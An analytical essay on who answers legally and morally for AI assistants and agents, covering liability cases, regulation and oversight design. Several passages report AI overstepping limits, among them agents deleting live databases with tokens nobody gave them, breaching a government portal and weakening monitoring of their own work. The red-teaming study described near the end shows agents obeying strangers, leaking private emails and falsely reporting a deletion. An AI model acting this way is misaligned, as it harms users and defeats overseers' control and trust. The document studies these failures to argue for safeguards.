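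Anthropic called the model reckless but still accepted responsibility. In July it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The September assessment also describes a decision for which people are clearly answerable. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained to accept failure when a task was legitimately blocked. It released the other because staff found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on safety tests. The company now considers leaving out that training a mistake.

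### When people blame machines

Many people already treat machines as blameworthy, but the experiments suggest that we can't tell from this which machines have intentions.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to rate responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, in stories about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant could only warn the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. It was active in some stories and inactive in others, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash.

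After a crash, participants assigned an active assistant 47 points more responsibility than an inactive one, and its driver 28 points less. When the car avoided the crash, the active assistant received 137 points more than the inactive one, and its driver 43 points less. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants mostly described the assistant as a tool rather than a colleague.

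An inactive device can hardly be responsible for much, so some of the increase is unsurprising. But when Longin and colleagues repeated the crash stories with another 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI, whether the device was active had no reliable effect on how responsible people judged the device or the driver to be. Describing a device as AI seems to be enough for people to give it a share of the responsibility, although this compares two separate studies.

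Advising therefore does not protect a system from blame, but it is less certain whether people blame a system more for acting. Longin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people held AI systems as responsible as humans when the systems made traffic decisions themselves. In their own study, people rated the assistant, which only advised, 68 points below the driver after a crash. This contrast suggests that acting attracts more blame, but they did not test a self-driving car, and differences between the scenarios could explain the contrast.

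One explanation for such judgements is that people credit machines with guilty states of mind. Kneer and Stuart (2021) tested this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, using a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new kind of fertiliser. Participants were willing both to blame the system and to call it reckless, and the two judgements were correlated. In a related experiment, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a human, a group and a robot that each knowingly ran the same risk. People blamed all three to a similar extent and attributed similar states of mind to them. They could say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but they generally did not.

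These experiments show how participants judged machines in stories that stipulated what the machine had calculated or recognised, which is what is in dispute about a real machine. A stronger reason for doubt is that participants gave the warning assistant 86 points more responsibility when the car avoided the crash than when it crashed, although the difference lay in what the driver managed to do after the warning. If the ratings tracked the assistant's intentions, they should have been about the same in both cases. The experiments are several years old, and people who now use AI agents every day may judge such systems differently.

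People can have reasons to hold something responsible that do not depend on its mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities confer responsibility as a status because it is useful, and that a community could treat an AI system as culpable without regarding it as conscious. Its precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owners are out of reach, without concluding that the ship intended harm. A person could reject the paper's general theory and still accept the point about ships, and the law has other standards that do not require intention.

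Blaming a machine also affects how people judge those around it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports that participants held a supervisor more responsible for a supervised AI system or robot than for a fully autonomous one. They held everyone else connected with the system more responsible when it was fully autonomous. If the airline's customers judge the same way, they will blame the clerk in B more than anyone who keeps an eye on C, and they will blame the developers more in C. Blaming the clerk more makes sense only if the clerk has time to check the drafts.

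## Who answers in law for what a system says and for what it does

The customer can recover her $250 from the airline without proving that the assistant meant to do anything, because civil courts mostly ask whether a company took reasonable care, kept its contracts or sold a safe product. But she would bring a different claim in each deployment, because the assistant in A told her something false and the assistant in C cancelled a ticket she wanted to keep.

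### A chatbot's false answer

Deployment A closely resembles the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated the opposite. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare after flying, and Air Canada refused.

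To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's. The airline's actual argument was odder, since it would also mean that the company was not liable for what its human clerks said.

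Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether false information came from a chatbot or a static page. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked, or to decide whether it was making assertions itself or only acting as the airline's proxy.

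By the same reasoning, the customer in A should get her $250, because she would have kept her ticket if the assistant had not invented a rebooking rule. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about its chatbot, so the tribunal could easily find that it had not taken reasonable care. An airline that had tested its assistant on thousands of fare questions could argue that it had been careful, and if a court agreed, the customer would bear the loss. Other courts also do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

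### Google's summaries in Munich

Google had a better argument than Air Canada, because its summaries draw on websites that other people wrote. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on the "AI Overviews" that appear above Google's search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of a German publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and unanswered calls. It also linked the publisher to another company, although none of the pages it cited made that connection and the first didn't mention the publisher at all.

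Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. Under German law, a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court rejected Google's argument because the overview had weighed and organised the information it found and added new claims. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the pages cited in it.

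Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which can make a publisher liable even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. It added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The court also worried about something like a responsibility gap. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false claim that took some research to disprove.

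The publisher did not have to prove that Google had been careless, because a German court can order someone to stop an unlawful interference regardless of fault. That makes this claim easier to win than Moffatt's, but an order to stop does not compensate anyone for harm already done. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is interim, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. Google maintains that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) also discusses a second German decision and describes the debate as still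 emerging.

Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace writers and doctors with software, because they wouldn't be liable for its mistakes. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than people could check by hand.

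Sometimes the person who relied on a system's false answer is held responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the court penalised them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares the lawyers to professionals who follow a consultant's advice but still have to question it. A passenger who asks an airline about its own fares has no duty to question the answer.

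### Can words be a defective product?

The most serious claims over chatbots concern deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life in 2024. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product because of its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not because of the ideas it expressed. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so those cases will not produce a final ruling on whether chatbots' words are protected speech.

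The judge's distinction matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

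The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. A chatbot is software that produces information, so courts will have to decide which harms to attribute to the software and which to the information. A family could argue, as Garcia did, that the design was at fault. That argument will be harder to make for someone whose only complaint is that an answer was false.

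The directive will not help the airline's customer in either deployment, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Product liability law in the United States usually excludes such losses too. She would need to rely on negligence or her contract.

### A deleted database and a breached portal

In deployment C, the contract gives her a simpler claim than she had in A, because the airline cancelled her ticket without her asking. A company that breaks a contract usually has to pay even if it was careful. She therefore does not need to prove negligence or reliance, unless she has to under the ticket's conditions. The airline pays in both deployments, but it has fewer defences in C, because its assistant acted rather than only spoke.

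Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to a loss. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without asking. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a kind of password, for PocketOS's cloud provider and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

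Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, the cloud provider accepted the token, and somebody had left the token where the agent could find it. Businesses usually settle who is responsible through their contracts, which often limit what a supplier has to pay. A car rental firm that lost its bookings would be in much the same position as the airline's customer, because it had not chosen the agent and could claim under its contract with PocketOS.

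Someone with no contract with anyone involved has less to rely on. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the government did not hear about this until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Emails and texts in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show delays within the government too.

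If a person had done this deliberately, it would be a crime. But Australia's offence of unauthorised access requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal, it is hard to see whom prosecutors could charge. The government could claim that OpenAI was negligent, but damages depend on losses, and Albanese called the direct effects minor, though he called the incident completely unacceptable. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) concluded in August that nobody could yet say who was liable for such breaches.

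For people outside any contract, an AI system's words can be easier to challenge in law than its acts. The Munich publisher could stop a false sentence without proving that anyone was at fault. A government whose computers an AI agent has entered may have to prove what somebody knew or failed to do.

### Autonomy as an excuse

Officials in the United States have tried to stop companies from blaming their software. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), holds the people who operate AI tools accountable, not the tools. Brinsa describes this as refusing to treat AI agents as independent actors, and expects responsibility to fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

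Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool was not enough to make its developer liable. The two positions can be reconciled, because a fake review did no harm until one of Rytr's customers decided to post it, while an agent can break into a computer without a decision by anyone outside the company running it. This is the difference between a mediated and a direct effect, though Ferguson may not have reasoned this way.

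The FTC enforces consumer protection law, which often does not require proof of intent. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this law covers what companies' AI agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may cover less of it.

Some states have passed laws that stop defendants from blaming an AI system. Since May 2024, a company in Utah that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or undertook the act. The law treats statements and acts the same way. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, applies to civil claims generally and bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

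These laws remove an excuse, but they don't make anyone liable. Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the person suing was partly to blame. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California, Cursor could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but it could ask who had left the token in the file. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that similarly concludes that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility in civil claims.

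### Contracts that software makes

In contract law, saying something can be the same as doing it. US lawmakers dealt with software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic messages, without an individual reviewing what it does. This definition is close to the test for a direct effect. The assistant in C qualifies, and the one in B does not as long as the clerk actually reads the drafts. A chatbot in A could qualify if its reply alone was enough to accept a customer's offer.

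Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knows about it. The act's official commentary treats such a program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left courts to decide the legal consequences.

Yao describes a case that tests this rule. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

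The agent only exchanged messages, but the businessman might reasonably have thought that he had a deal. If the agent was Heyneman's tool, as the US act's commentary suggests, Heyneman was bound by the deal. If it was more like an employee, a court would ask whether Heyneman had given it authority to spend that much, or had led the businessman to think he had. Yao argues that a general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a payment of that size.

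The 1999 act also sometimes lets a person undo a transaction if they made an error in dealing with a company's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. This rule doesn't fit the customer in C. Nobody asked her to confirm, but the error was the assistant's, because it misread her message. Her better argument is that she never agreed to cancel, so there is no transaction to undo.

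### Liability without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, and that companies could escape liability by using them wherever the law requires an intention. For laws that depend on a state of mind, they recommend objective standards. A court could presume that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether it met a standard such as reasonable care. In practice, the people and organisations behind the program would have to meet that standard.

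Under this approach, the customer's claim largely doesn't depend on whether the refund assistant intended anything. The approach is harder to accept in criminal law, where it could mean punishing an engineer for an intention that nobody had.

The choice of standard can also decide who pays. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

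B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the assistant wrongly issues one refund in ten thousand and each mistake costs a customer $250. The expected loss is then 2.5 cents per refund. If a clerk's time costs a dollar per refund, the airline is not careless for doing without the clerk. But a button that asks the customer to confirm costs almost nothing, so leaving it out probably is careless. If the assistant got one refund in a hundred wrong, the expected loss would rise to $2.50 and the clerk would be worth paying for.

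Strict liability would make the airline pay for every mistake, including those that were not worth preventing. It could recover the 2.5 cents through its fares. The customer would surely prefer that, since under a negligence standard she could lose $250 to a mistake that a careful airline chose to tolerate.

### Following the log

Yao wants courts to look for the point where a system departed from what someone had authorised it to do. Yao draws on Bratman's work on planning, but does not claim that AI systems have plans or intentions in the full sense. A court would examine the log of messages, tool calls and approvals. It would then classify the harmful step by asking whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the system had permission to take the step, and whether the step was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation.

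Yao then borrows rules that courts already apply to people who work together:

- Unauthorised means: a person sets the goal and the system chooses a harmful way to reach it. This resembles hiring an independent contractor, since a client who does not control how a contractor works is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable for giving the system too much freedom.
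- Bad advice: the system recommends something and a person carries it out. Responsibility depends on whether the system made its sources and uncertainty clear enough for that person to question the advice.
- A new goal: the system starts pursuing something that nobody asked for. This resembles a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own and the employer stops being liable. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

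A human contractor or employee in these situations could usually be sued, but software cannot pay damages, so in each analogy Yao has to make someone else liable. As a result, a developer's liability becomes stricter the further its system strays from its instructions. This gives developers a good reason to build in checks, but it is a policy choice that does not follow from the older rules.

The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised means, because it served Heyneman's goal of getting into the event. The PocketOS deletion probably was too. The agent was trying to fix a credential problem in the course of its work, but it used a token nobody had given it and did something drastic without asking.

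In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) would put more responsibility on whoever receives a system's output, because an autonomous recipient is free to refuse what another agent offers and is therefore responsible for accepting it. Taken strictly, that would make the customer in A responsible for believing the rebooking rule, and Moffatt responsible for believing Air Canada. The customer in C accepted nothing, so her loss would fall on the airline, since Burgess holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent. This proposal gives more weight than any of the others to the difference between telling and doing. But Burgess also thinks that an AI agent should protect its users from harm, and it is hard to see how customers could judge an airline's statements about its own rules.

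### Pomeranians and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose sorting AI systems into four classes by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, roughly as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains the classes.

| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a responsible owner** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients |
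| **Has no responsible owner** | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York City's chatbot, for example, told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and the city remains responsible for such mistakes. In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard, 2026), Weinstock puts Air Canada's chatbot in the same class and adds that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The airline's assistant would therefore be a Pomeranian in A and closer to a pit bull in C. The airline would be liable in both cases, but C would need stricter rules.

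The scheme treats having an owner and being under control as much the same thing, but a dog that has slipped its leash still has an owner, who is usually the person to sue. Farrar mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. Those agents and the one in the Medicare portal were out of control, but everyone knew whose they were.

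Weinstock's example of a fox has a similar problem. An AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and Weinstock describes the agent as having no owner. But Yao's account of what appears to be the same incident includes an operator who had reportedly told the agent to find bugs and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before it appeared. So at least some of the agents Weinstock would class as foxes may be pets whose owners have not come forward.

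### Companies run by AI

The law could make owners easier to find by requiring every AI system to have one on record. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace a contract or payment to the A-corp and then to its owners.

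Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision, so they want the law to influence the agents directly. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and that an A-corp has less of both if it has to pay damages. The AI systems running it would therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm, even if obeying the law was not one of their goals. They would also have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and A-corps whose systems chose badly would eventually run out of money.

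This could work only if the systems respond to such incentives as predicted. A refund assistant that keeps no memory between customers would have no record of a fine, so the airline would have to change the assistant. Ordinary liability already encourages the airline to do that.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's objection that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers can be legal persons, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but AI systems would make its decisions. Timaite and Castelle's worry about "agency washing" also applies, since a company could put its riskiest agents into an A-corp with little money.

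### Who pays for the refund?

Yao's proposal and the A-corp lead to different defendants in deployment C. Under Yao's test, the defendant depends on whose goal the court starts from. If it starts from the customer's goal of learning a figure, the refund looks like a new goal, because nothing connects learning a figure to voiding her ticket, and the developer would be strictly liable. If it starts from the airline's goal of handling refund requests, the refund was an ordinary step taken in error, and the airline would be liable for letting the assistant pay out money without asking the customer to confirm.

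Starting from the airline's goal makes more sense, because the airline set the assistant's permissions and could easily have added a confirmation step, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not have known that its model would issue refunds. Starting from the customer's goal could also leave her with nothing, because the law usually limits claims against a product's maker for purely financial loss.

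If the airline had instead set up an A-corp to run its refunds, the customer would sue the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would also allow a claim against its owner, the airline, if the airline could reasonably have prevented the harm.

| | Yao | Arbel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays the $250** | The airline, or the developer if the refund counts as a new goal | The A-corp |
| **Who else might pay** | Whoever else failed to limit the assistant's powers | The airline, if it could reasonably have prevented the loss |
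| **Main evidence** | The log of messages, payments and approvals | The digital certificate attached to the refund |
| **What could leave her unpaid** | The liable company has no money | The A-corp has no money and the airline took reasonable care |

For this customer, the A-corp adds little, because she already knows which airline sold her the ticket and has a contract with it. It could make her worse off if the airline kept the A-corp short of money. She would gain more from it if her own AI agent had booked through a chain of other agents and nobody could tell which of them had cancelled the ticket. Yao's method would also be hard to apply there, since it depends on logs that the companies most likely to be liable often control. Yao argues that a court should count a missing log against whoever was in charge of keeping it.

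## What kind of oversight each classification calls for

Liability rules determine who pays the customer her $250 after a mistake, but whoever runs the assistant also has to prevent the next one. If the assistant only talks, its users need to know what they are talking to, and its answers need to be true. If it can issue refunds, somebody has to decide in advance what it may do, because nobody will read each output before it takes effect.

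### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the rule should help people judge how far to trust what they read or hear. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

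An airline that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name is a provider, so it has this duty in both A and C. It must tell the customer by the first exchange. Calling the program an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions. Because anyone may use an airline's website, the notice must also suit children, older people and people with disabilities.

The European Commission counts something as interaction only if information or actions can pass both ways, and the interaction must also be direct. If an employee writes to a customer with help from AI, the customer is interacting directly with the employee. So if the clerk in B also checked and sent the assistant's messages, the airline would not have to label them. This exemption requires a proper review, so if the clerk forwarded four hundred messages unread, the airline would have to disclose the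 AI.

The rule does not cover software that completes sentences. The program that suggested "fare does not qualify for a refund" to a clerk could therefore contribute to a refusal without the passenger learning that AI was involved.

AI agents have to disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. If this rule had applied in Davos, the agent that agreed to the sponsorship would have had to tell the Swiss businessman that it was an AI acting for Sebastian Heyneman. The businessman would then have known whom to ask before relying on the deal.

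Disclosing that an assistant is AI does not make its answers true. The customer in A could have known she was talking to AI and still believed the false rebooking rule. Someone has to check what the assistant tells people, and Article 50(1) does not assign that task to anyone.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes one way to do this. Cyber Sierra built a system that answers security questionnaires and found that it sometimes relied on expired documents. The company linked the documents to their dates and versions so that the system would use only current ones. It also had a second model check whether the evidence supported each answer, and the system stopped if it failed its checks three times. An airline could do much the same with its fare rules.

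### Companion chatbots

California regulates a narrower group of systems more strictly. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law applies whether or not such a chatbot is really a social partner.

The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging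 the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The three-hour reminder addresses a problem that checking individual answers would miss, since a teenager could spend all evening with a chatbot whose every reply was harmless. But a reminder may not get a lonely teenager to stop. The duties towards minors also apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives a company little reason to find out. Megan Garcia complained in her lawsuit of just such a failure to confirm ages.

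The California law exempts bots used only for customer service, including the airline's assistant. That makes sense for most questions about refunds. But people who ask about bereavement fares have often just lost someone, and a few may say things that suggest they need a crisis service. The airline would be wise to prepare for this even though the law does not require it.

### Fifty steps with nobody watching

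In a conversation, a person reads each reply before anything else happens. If the customer in A asks about her flight to Lisbon and gets an answer about Madrid, she will probably notice and ask again. An agent that works unattended bases each step on its own last output, so a mistake can carry through to the end.

Suppose the airline gives the assistant in C a fifty-step job to do overnight, such as rebooking passengers from a cancelled flight. At the 98% reliability of Barandiaran and Almendros's cake-baking system, it would have only about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of finishing without an error. This assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent of one another, and that nobody corrects them, including the assistant. Now suppose that a person checks every step, and catches and fixes a share c of the errors. The chance of finishing with no uncorrected error becomes

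(1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))^50

| Share of errors the person catches | Chance of no uncorrected error in 50 steps |
|---|---|
| **None** | 36% |
| **10%** | 40% |
| **50%** | 61% |
| **90%** | 90% |

A clerk who skims four hundred drafts in an afternoon may be close to the second row. A person in the conversation helps mainly with mistakes they can recognise. The customer in A might catch nearly every answer about the wrong city, but she had no way of knowing that the rebooking rule was invented.

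Real errors are not independent. An assistant that misreads the passenger list at step three may get most of the later steps wrong for the same reason. For the same average reliability, clustered errors mean more runs without errors, but more errors in the runs that fail. Current models also often notice and fix their own mistakes, which the calculation doesn't include.

Better models help a great deal. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a job of fifty unattended steps succeeds about 95% of the time. But an airline with a more reliable assistant will probably give it longer jobs, and a job of a thousand steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

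### Limits, approvals and a way to stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Related articles require the system to keep logs and the overseers to have the necessary training and authority.

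These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment did not postpone the duties for systems that interact directly with people.

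| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 50(1)** | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| **California's SB 243** | Notices, a suicide protocol and protection for minors | In force, with annual reports due from July 2027 |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Not yet applicable |
| **Singapore's framework** | Limits, approvals, logs and named owners for agents | Voluntary guidance |

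Article 14 may not help the airline's customer even in 2028, because it covers only high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its field of use. A program that rates job applicants can count as high-risk even though it has no direct effects, while one that refunds airline tickets does not clearly belong to any of the listed fields. The EU has therefore not divided its rules between systems that talk and systems that act.

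In Singapore's framework, IMDA asks companies to assess an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) separately from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). An agent should have only the access its task requires, and software should enforce that limit wherever possible, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is a weaker safeguard.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit wiped a live database even though its user had told it not to touch live data. Without permission to write to that database, the agent could not have wiped it, however it read the instruction. Similarly, the payment system in C could reject any refund that the customer had not confirmed by pressing a button, so the assistant would not void her ticket if it misread her message.

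IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. Its examples of irreversible steps include deleting data, making payments and sending communications. An agent can easily move a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to someone outside the company. Some messages may therefore need the same approval as a payment.

Having a person approve every action would be slow, so companies sort actions by risk. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of request to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by proposing a solution that the user confirms. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposal. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

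The refund in C is harder to classify, because the airline can take back the $400 but may already have sold the seat. The airline could make the refund easier to reverse by holding each cancelled seat for an hour.

IMDA also wants every agent to have its own identity, which the company ties to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Someone still has to be responsible for any supervising agent. Nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have. Logs should be impossible to delete, and an agent should not go ahead if the person who approves its actions can't be reached.

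Finally, someone needs to be able to take the agent offline. Stopping a chatbot is fairly simple, although the airline should still correct what the chatbot has told people. If an agent is stopped halfway through the overnight rebooking, passengers could be left with no seat on either flight, so the airline also needs a plan for finishing the job by hand. The agent must not have access to the controls. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

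### Agents that obeyed strangers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested six agents that had few of these limits. Some ran on Claude Opus and others on the open model Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual computer, email, a chat server, a lasting memory and a command line with no tool restrictions. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

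One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, got the researcher's approval, checked again and went ahead. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still on the provider's website and had to reinstall Ash's email software. Ash had asked for approval before a drastic step, as Singapore's framework would recommend, but it should have asked its owner instead of the researcher.

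Ash also gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent refused to reveal its owner's social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but sent the whole email containing the number when the researcher asked for that instead.

The agents did resist some attempts. One noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and to another agent, and warned the other agent. The two agents then agreed to be more careful.

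Shapira and colleagues concluded that people tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but that agents "do not reliably behave as if they are accountable to that owner". "Accountable" here refers to whom the agents answer to, not whether they deserve blame. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

A language model receives instructions and other information as the same kind of text. Its prompt can name the owner, but the model cannot reliably verify that a message comes from that person. This is one reason to put permission checks outside the model. For example, a payment system can require a passenger to log in before it approves a refund, however convincing a stranger's message to the assistant is.

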